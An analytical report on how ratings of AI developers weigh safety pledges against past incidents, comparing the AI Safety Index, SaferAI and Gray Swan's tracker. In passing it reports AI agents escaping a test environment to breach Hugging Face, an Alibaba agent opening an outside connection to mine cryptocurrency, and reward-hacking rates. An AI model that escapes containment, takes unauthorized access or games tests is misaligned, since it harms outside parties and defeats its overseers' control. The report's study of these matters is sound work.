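# How Safety Ratings of AI Developers Should Weigh Future Targets Against Past Incidents

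## What a safety rating is and what evidence it can use

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published grade or score for how safely the company develops and deploys AI. Many are composite ratings, which combine several indicators into one score. For instance, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies letter grades based on 37 indicators. The non-profit SaferAI also publishes ratings. The evidence for a rating includes what a company has announced it will do and what its systems have already done, and the rater has to decide how much each should count.

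OpenAI's summer of 2026 is a hard case for safety ratings. In July, models that the company was evaluating broke out of their test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. Four weeks later, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a plan to isolate research systems more strictly, monitor models more widely and revise its main safety policy. By then it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

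At the end of that August, a rater could have raised OpenAI's grade because the company had stopped valuable work and accepted real losses. A rater could also have lowered it because the breach hit an outside party and OpenAI's own technical report of August 26 showed that the company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A third option was to leave the grade unchanged, on the view that neither the breach nor the plan reveals much about the next model. The index's reviewers have apparently not had to choose yet. Their evidence closed on June 3, and in early December the Future of Life Institute's home page showed no later edition.

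### Who uses ratings, and for what

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article for business technology buyers, treats the index as a benchmark of how well a vendor governs itself, but warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. It advises procurement and security teams to ask vendors for current test results, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any material change to their safety commitments.

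A buyer who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines has a narrower need. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), Zico Kolter, co-founder of the testing company Gray Swan, said that such a buyer wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". This need concerns the model itself, so the developer's plans for next year have little bearing on it.

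Regulators need much of the same evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Investors can treat a rating as a hint of future lawsuits or forced pauses. Staff can use it to choose an employer, because the Future of Life Institute's index covers whistleblower protection, and its recommendations criticize Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The press reports the grades widely, and the institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature* among the publications that covered earlier editions.

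The rated companies also read the grades, and the index lists ways each company could improve its score "with relatively modest effort". The choice of weights therefore matters, because developers have a reason to write documents if raters give credit for them.

### Pledges, practices and outcomes

A pledge is a company's public statement that it will do, reach or refrain from something in future. OpenAI made one in August when it wrote "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", referring to its policy on dangerous capabilities. This pledge has no date or measure, so almost any revision would fulfil it. A declared target is a pledge with a measurable goal. In the same document, OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. Anyone with access to OpenAI's logs could check whether it meets this target.

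A practice indicator measures what a company does now, such as testing before release. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all evaluation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) runs that use tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Before that, it focused monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and left some tool-using runs unmonitored. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. A rater has some reason to take a practice more seriously when it requires that much extra computing power.

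An outcome indicator measures results, chiefly incidents and scores on safety tests. An incident is an event, such as the Hugging Face breach, in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorization in a way that could have caused it. Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, for example, provides test scores for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model processes. iAfrica reported that, within 15 attacks, the testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Unlike an incident, such a test can be repeated on every new model, but the testers choose the conditions, and real attackers may choose others.

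Real documents are harder to sort. OpenAI says it now requires monitoring, which is a claim about the present, but outsiders know this from OpenAI's own post. Without an audit, they have to take the company's word for a reported practice, just as they do for a pledge. The reported practice is still somewhat better evidence, because a leak or an inspection can expose a false claim about the present right away, while no one can show that a pledge was broken until it is due.

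Items of evidence also move from one kind to another. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported wider monitoring, new safety reviews and models held back from release. By the company's own account, part of what it had described in August as work under way had become practice. A rater who had already given credit for the August plan would need to replace that credit in November, because adding more would count the same improvement twice.

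### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers have long faced the related problem of judging a hazardous operation before it fails. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines leading indicators as proactive, preventive and predictive measures that show how well safety activities are working. Lagging indicators measure how often events such as injuries and deaths have occurred. At a refinery, the share of safety valves overdue for inspection would be a leading indicator, and the number of fires last year would be a lagging one. OSHA advises employers to use leading indicators to drive change and lagging indicators to measure whether their safety programme works. *Health and Safety Programs*, from the Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety, also recommends using both because each has limitations that the other can balance.

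A well-known warning against judging safety mainly by past accidents followed the disaster at BP's Texas City refinery. A panel led by James Baker examined the oil company's US refineries and reported in January 2007. In a passage that Hopkins (2009) quotes, the panel called it "ill-advised" to rely exclusively or predominantly on lagging indicators of process safety, meaning the control of hazards such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP's reliance on these indicators had impaired its ability to detect deterioration in process safety.

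Hopkins distinguishes this from another of the panel's findings, that companies should not treat indicators of personal safety (falls, cuts, vehicle accidents) as measures of process safety. Both kinds of safety can have leading and lagging indicators, so a company can use leading indicators and still be tracking the wrong hazard. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives the example of the lost-time injury rate, which can't show whether a process safety problem is developing. Similarly, a low rate of rude or mistaken chatbot answers is probably weak evidence about whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment.

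Leading indicators give managers a chance to act early, but according to IChemE they are "not predictive of the future" either. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging can also depend on which event the rater is considering. Axios, citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27, weeks before the breach. The alert was a lagging indicator of whatever triggered it and a leading indicator of the breach.

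Practice indicators correspond roughly to leading indicators and outcome indicators to lagging ones, but pledges have no obvious counterpart. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that a company already has a suitable safety management system and focuses on checking it. Such a check could not measure an inspection programme that a refinery plans to start next year. HSE adds that other enterprises needing similar assurance can use the same model, so applying it to AI developers would be reasonable. But a rater who counts pledges as leading indicators, because both seem to concern the future, is treating promises as measurements.

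### Prediction and accountability

How much each kind of evidence should count depends on what the rating is for. A rater may want to predict how much harm a company's systems are likely to do over, say, the next year, or to hold the company to account for what it did.

If a rating is meant to predict harm, a past incident matters only as far as it changes the estimate of future harm. The July breach should count for less and less in such a rating if OpenAI has closed the holes that its agents used. A pledge counts in proportion to how likely the company is to keep it and how much difference that would make. If the rating is meant to hold the company accountable, later repairs don't reduce the weight of the original failure. The missed warnings weigh heavily because OpenAI had a chance to act on them. A new plan earns no credit yet, but it sets a standard for judging the company later.

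Prediction and accountability also lead to different ratings when developers differ only in luck. Suppose two developers run equally weak test environments, and agents escape from only one. A predictive rater should grade the two almost alike, and might even prefer the developer that had the escape if it has since made repairs. A rater concerned with accountability could blame both for carelessness, but only the developer that had the escape also has to answer to someone it harmed.

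The purposes are connected, since accountability can change future conduct. If a new plan reliably cancels an incident's effect on the grade, developers have less reason to prevent incidents. So even a reader who cares only about the future may want past incidents to count for more than their predictive value. But the more heavily raters punish disclosed incidents, the more a developer gains by keeping incidents quiet. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily outsiders can discover an incident that the company would rather not report.

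A buyer choosing a supplier for next year mostly wants to predict how developers will behave, while a legislator investigating a breach mostly wants to hold the developer accountable. A single letter grade can mislead either of them if the rater does not state which purpose the weights serve.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of the pledges that raters read are in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published a framework by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to apply safeguards or halt deployment or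 development if a model reaches a set level of that capability. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

These pledges are conditional, so nobody can see whether the company will keep one until the condition arises. In its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations.

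California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's document under both that law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the text of such frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries including aviation and nuclear power. A high grade shows that a company has written a good policy, but practice indicators are needed to judge whether the company follows it.

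### Why AI makes the weighing harder

A refinery may run much the same equipment for decades, so its accident record becomes more informative over time, but AI developers replace their main product within months. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cyber capabilities, then concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out the more dangerous Critical level for its successor, Astra. By December, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. One model's incident record may therefore reflect a system that is weaker, or better behaved, than the one a buyer will use. The company's staff, habits and monitoring carry over from model to model, which is a reason to give its practices considerable weight.

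The worst harms have never occurred, so raters cannot estimate their likelihood from a count of past incidents. OpenAI's definition of Critical capabilities, which METR quotes, refers to a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". A careful company would have a record of zero catastrophes, but so would a careless one whose models have only just become capable of causing one. For these harms, a rater has to rely on practices, tests and perhaps conditional pledges. Pledges are weak evidence, and the lack of past incidents is the best reason to include them in a rating at all.

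Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica noted, so a company that discloses less can end up with a cleaner record. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. After the July breach, Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which was the victim, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI did bring in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, but it worked with them on the assessment and used the results to inform its own technical report.

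More evidence is coming from outside the developers. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, although it developed a dozen new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors get access to logs and research systems and publish their findings, raters could check claims such as OpenAI's about its 30-minute alerts without relying on the company's own account.

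## How current ratings of AI developers score pledges and results

Raters must decide how far to trust companies' own claims, and three of them take very different approaches. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to weigh policies, practices and results together. SaferAI scores only companies' written safety frameworks, and Gray Swan scores only how models behave in tests.

### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

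The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and sent it on June 3 to seven outside reviewers, a mix of machine learning professors and governance specialists. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades only in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise.

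The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can give deaths more weight than benchmark scores and another can do the opposite. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much a given lawsuit or signature counted.

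The table gives the overall results and the grades in three of the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F | D- |
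| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The institute seems to round scores down when it converts them to letters. xAI's six domain letters average 0.45, but its overall score is 0.65, and the other eight companies also score higher than their letters imply. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute lists it as a C in its report's table but a C+ in the text.

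### What the domains measure

The Current Harms domain comes closest to scoring results. The Future of Life Institute describes it as covering demonstrated safety outcomes "rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are sets of safety tests designed by outside groups. One, Stanford's AIR-Bench, has 5,694 tests and measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. Another, from the Center for AI Safety, includes a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A fifth indicator, new in this edition, covers major safety incidents and how the company responded. The other four cover watermarks, user privacy, military use and protection against fine-tuning (further training, which can remove a model's safeguards), and are mostly about practices and policies despite the domain's description.

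The entries under the incidents indicator vary a lot. OpenAI's includes lawsuits over deaths that families blame on ChatGPT. Alibaba's concerns ROME, an agent that opened a connection to an outside address during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers reported this in their paper, and the reviewers gave the company credit for having "properly addressed it". Mistral's entry is about hackers who stole its source code. The reviewers have to decide how a theft from a company compares with a death linked to a chatbot.

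Risk Assessment covers practices, and the institute again says that it looks at implemented assessments, not stated commitments. Reviewers praised the breadth of OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Readers can learn a good deal about how a company works from such details, but the institute can't verify them and says that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

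The Safety Frameworks domain covers published policy. The remaining three domains mix different kinds of evidence. Existential Safety combines a company's stated strategy for extreme risks with its research record and internal controls. Information Sharing covers what companies disclose, how they lobby and which voluntary commitments they have joined. Governance and Accountability covers both a company's written whistleblowing policy and its treatment of employees who spoke up. Reviewers found that the treatment did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

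Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for governance, although none had reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some reviewers noted the clean record, while others found little to evaluate. A higher grade would have rewarded companies for publishing almost nothing about how they treat their staff, although an F seems harsh for a company with no known failures.

### The weight of one indicator

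Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. If they weighted all indicators in a domain equally, the incidents indicator would make up 1.9% of the total grade, because it is one of nine in a domain worth a sixth of the grade. Information Sharing, also worth a sixth, has ten indicators, five of which concern voluntary cooperation. Together those five would make up 8.3% of the total, more than four times the weight of the whole record of incidents.

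This comparison exaggerates the weight of pledges, because some of the five indicators record participation rather than pledges. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it submitted a report under the G7's Hiroshima process, a voluntary disclosure scheme. A third records whether it endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is more a policy position than a promise about the company's own conduct. The other two cover the EU's Code of Practice and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These two would carry 3.3%, still nearly twice the weight of incidents.

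A broader grouping of the 37 indicators gives a similar result. The four sets of tests and the incidents indicator would make up about 9% of the grade. Written policies and commitments would make up about a third, counting the four indicators on safety frameworks, the two on whistleblowing policy, the one on existential safety strategy, and the EU and Seoul commitments. Other people might group a few of these differently, but that probably wouldn't close the gap.

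Averaging by domain also limited how much the new incidents indicator could affect the grade. The institute added it and the military indicator to Current Harms, which previously had seven indicators and still counts for a sixth of the grade. If indicators within a domain are weighted equally, the two additions would have reduced the weight of the test results and the domain's other existing indicators, but not that of the policy indicators in other domains.

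Reviewers appear to have given incidents far more than a ninth of the weight in the Current Harms domain. The Future of Life Institute reports the same average for Google's and xAI's models on three of the four sets of tests, and xAI's average is better on the fourth. The comparison is rough because two of Google's averages don't match the component scores printed below them. Google got a C for Current Harms, while xAI got an F. Google's stronger watermarking may explain part of the difference, but the published criticism of xAI concerns the mass generation of sexualized images, including images of minors. Meta's new model had no results on any of the four sets, and reviewers gave Meta a D-, citing problems with children's safety that had led to a $375 million jury verdict.

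Test results also mattered. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index's framework isn't suited to its approach to developing models, NDTV reported. Mistral releases its model weights. The fine-tuning indicator counts against companies that do this because users can remove the safeguards, but the privacy indicator counts in their favour because customers can run the models on their own machines. Mistral also had the worst average on all four sets of tests, which has little to do with how the institute treats open models.

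### What a bad incident record costs

xAI's case can be used to work out how much a bad record costs in the overall score. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had created about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, and that around 23,000 of them depicted children. The company first blamed its users and later announced restrictions, but investigators then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

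If reviewers had given xAI a C- for Current Harms, as they did Z.ai and Alibaba, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to between 0.82 and 0.93. That would have turned its overall F into a D- and moved it from seventh place to fifth at best. A C- is worth 1.7 points, and the domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. The institute seems to round down, so xAI's F in the domain could stand for anything from 0 to 0.69, and the better grade would have added between about 0.17 and 0.28.

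A company with an A+ in the other five domains and an F for Current Harms would still score 5 × 4.3 / 6, or 3.58, which is a B+. The index averages the domain scores, so a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. A company whose products had done serious harm could therefore earn a respectable grade through good documents and thorough testing. No company is close to this position now, since the highest overall grade is Anthropic's C+.

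Giving results more weight would hardly change the current ranking, because companies with poor results mostly have poor policies and practices too. If Current Harms counted twice as much as each of the other domains, only Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 points apart, could swap places. The choice of weights currently affects what companies have reason to work on more than how they rank. It would affect the ranking more if a company with excellent policies had very poor results.

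July's breach of Hugging Face may be the first such test for OpenAI, which has the second-best grade for its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute has not yet graded OpenAI on the breach. The previous winter edition of the institute's AI Safety Index came out in December 2025.

### Credit for signing

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no published safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, they still received some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for "signing" relevant commitments, though one reviewer called these "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba received slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams. Both got a D-, which adds about 0.12 to an overall score, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

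The credit was small, but it is unclear what it was for. Signatories at the Seoul summit promised to publish a safety framework. In the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues list Mistral and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) among six companies that made this promise and did not publish one. They report that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Each pair received one D- and one F, so neither signing at Seoul nor failing to deliver visibly affected the grade. A rater who gives credit for a signature should presumably withdraw it when the company doesn't keep its promise. The Seoul commitments also have their own indicator under Information Sharing, so the same signature can earn credit in two domains.

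One of the index's key findings, that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", is a reason to give them even less credit. The Future of Life Institute bases this finding on a gap between the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. For instance, reviewers pointed out that OpenAI had opposed California's Senate Bill 53, and they called Google "largely uncooperative on policy" despite the public messages of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

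This is good evidence that a rater shouldn't predict a company's lobbying from its chief executive's concern about AI risk. It is weaker evidence about specific pledges, because a company can oppose a safety law and still test its models as it said it would. The institute's other complaint, that four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, is more relevant to whether a pledge deserves credit.

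### SaferAI's scores for written policy

SaferAI rates safety frameworks alone, and in much more detail than the index. Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria each, which makes 780 separate scores. They published their reasons and the relevant quotations for every score. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally:

- **Risk identification:** how the company finds and models possible dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
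- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is near the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards the company will apply, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion that it doesn't mention and 10% for a bare acknowledgement. Scores then rise through 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% as the text becomes more detailed and complete, up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept. A company could meet it by naming an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for chemical and biological risks. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining such limits, often because they relied on words like "severe"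 or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

Firm wording such as "we will" also scores higher than "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders examine a company's plans before the danger arises. On some criteria, a company can earn the points another way, such as by having outsiders run evaluations it doesn't do itself.

The overall score is the average of the four dimensions. Anthropic has the highest of the twelve companies at 34%, based on 26% for risk identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. OpenAI follows with 33%, the median is 18%, and Cohere comes last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It may be more useful to compare them with 51%, which a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve has published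 for each criterion. A company with the median score could nearly triple it this way.

The scores are somewhat dated. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

SaferAI now rates only frameworks, but its first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework formally commits a company to continuing work, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown dangers in 2022, but its framework does not mention the practice, so a rater can't tell whether it continues. Second, large companies publish much more than small ones, which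 could tilt the scores in their favour. Third, reports on individual models vary in depth, even within one company.

Another argument for rating the text is that if a company states exactly how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it later relaxes the limit, which they can't do if the original promise was vague. The text may also have legal force, since California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. So a high score from SaferAI can be valuable to a rater who wants to hold companies to account, even if it is weak evidence that they will comply.

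A rater who wants to predict harm has more reason to be careful. By design, an incident can lower a company's SaferAI score only if the company changes its policy afterwards. OpenAI's failure to act on warnings before the July breach would not change its score, but the score could rise if OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework, as it promised in August. The criteria also don't test whether a promised process is any good. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

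Stelling and colleagues looked only at text when they scored xAI. They gave it 22% for risk identification, the same as Google DeepMind, and it was one of only two companies to publish concrete accounts of how its models might cause a catastrophe. But xAI had released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The missing report does not affect xAI's score, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method.

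The choice of evidence can also change the order of companies. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework is more explicit about threats and about monitoring models after release, while Google's uses more discretionary language. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The institute's reviewers also put Google ahead, even on safety frameworks alone, where Google got a C and Meta a C-. They used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence, so much of the disagreement must come from how people judged the same documents. Because the two ratings share this evidence, their agreement in placing Anthropic and OpenAI at the top is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

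SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The authors disclose this, and readers can check their reasoning line by line, but the result is still awkward for a rater.

### A rating from test results alone

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, reports how models perform on 17 benchmarks. It gives no credit for policies and deducts nothing for past incidents. According to iAfrica, the benchmarks cover hazards such as prompt injection, manipulative design and reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. The list also includes excessive use of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and ideological bias. Anyone turning the results into a single safety grade would have to decide whether to count excessive token use as a safety problem.

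The tracker is more current than the index's test results. The institute used results for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gray Swan has tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. Models also differ much more than most companies' policies do. GPT-6.2 Astra engaged in reward hacking 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

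Figures like these are about the best information available to a buyer who plans to use one of these models, provided that the test scenarios resemble the buyer's own tasks. They are less informative about the company. Five months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has the best result for reward hacking. It may have fixed much of what went wrong, but the tracker can't confirm this. The breach depended partly on how well the company isolated and watched its models during its own evaluations, and outside tests of a released model don't show how its developer handles the next one before release.

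A rater who grades Google only on tests must still decide which model should represent the company. Gemini 4 Argon had the tracker's best result for prompt injection, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst for reward hacking. The rater could average Google's models, weight them by how many people use them, or count only the most capable one, and each choice could give Google a different grade.

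## How often AI developers have kept their safety pledges

The AI Safety Index gave some companies credit for signing commitments, and SaferAI gives more points for firm promises than for tentative ones. Whether a rater should do either depends largely on how often companies keep their promises. Ideally, the rater would estimate the chance that a company will keep each pledge in full and on time, but there is too little evidence to do so. Researchers have checked one large set of commitments company by company, and reviewers, journalists and former employees have followed a handful of others.

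### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers, to protect unreleased model weights (a model's learned parameters) from theft, to reward people who report vulnerabilities, and to mark AI-generated images and audio. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to monitor them.

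A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. Its article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found better red-teaming (in which people probe a model for flaws) and more watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. On average, they found evidence for 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

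These percentages measure what companies have disclosed. Wang and colleagues accepted only documents that the companies had released themselves, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They gave a zero when they found no relevant document or when the documents didn't prove enough. A company that scored zero may therefore have broken its promise, or kept it without publishing enough evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish this kind of evidence.

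The difference matters most for the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports average 17%.) A company that guards its weights well has a reason to hide its methods from thieves, and some of the signatories develop few models of their own. Secrecy probably doesn't explain all of the zeros, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three security measures. A company can evidently describe some of its security without compromising it.

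Other scores are too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92%, partly because many companies make no audio or image models and passed automatically. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

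Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. That isn't especially high for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For instance, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. The researchers required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, though a different reading of "empower" could have produced a very different score.

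A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's authors, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that it wasn't clear whether companies would have taken the same measures anyway. All 16 companies, for example, reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise in any case. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the commitments asked for, in which case a rater would learn more from knowing which companies signed than from the fact that they did.

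A rater therefore can't treat the 53% as the probability that a company will keep a pledge. Companies that disclosed nothing may have done better than their scores show, but lenient scoring raises the figure, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Eight other pledges

The table lists eight further pledges whose outcome someone has reported. The last two are only a few months old.

| Pledge | When due | What happened | Result |
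|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026: monitor its models more widely | No date | OpenAI reported wider monitoring in November | Kept, by its own account |
| OpenAI, September 2026: work with an independent auditor or evaluator | December 31, 2026 | It signed agreements with four assessors in November | Apparently kept, and early |
| Signatories at the Seoul summit, 2024: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Most published one, but six did not | Kept by most, missed by six |
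| xAI, in its framework: share evaluation results | Ongoing | It released Grok 4 without a report on the model | Missed at release |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at danger thresholds | When a model approaches a threshold | All four had weakened or dropped the pledge by July 2026 | Weakened before a clear test |
| OpenAI: give at least 20% of its computing power to safety | Ongoing | A former employee said the company had not done so | Impossible to check |
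| OpenAI, September 2026: give outside evaluators employee-like access | No date | It agreed to short pilots with narrower access | Partly kept so far |
| Anthropic, September 2026: give outside evaluators employee-like access | No date | It named a first evaluator, with terms still unsettled in October | Still open |

None of the eight is clearly a promise kept late, mainly because most had no deadline. The Seoul promise was due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and some companies may have missed that date and published later. METR's count of twelve published frameworks dates from later that year, so it doesn't show how many were on time.

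The Seoul promise is the easiest to judge, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic said that over 16 companies had committed to follow safety plans, so the six that published nothing would be about a third of the signatories or somewhat fewer. That is a high failure rate for a promise to write and post a document. That rate doesn't measure whether the other companies follow their frameworks, and xAI's release of Grok 4 without a report suggests that a company may not.

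Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has kept its commitment to devote 20% of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed that it had not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. To check, a rater would need OpenAI's records of how it uses its computing power and a definition of safety work. For example, OpenAI now uses a good deal of computing power to monitor its own agents, and a generous definition could include all of it.

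### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model could prevent more harm than any other pledge in the table, but it is also the most expensive to keep. The reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

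The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios noted that several of its reviewers are also prominent advocates. Readers may therefore want to discount the reviewers' judgement of the companies' motives. The policy changes are easier to verify, because the companies publish their policies and anyone can compare the versions.

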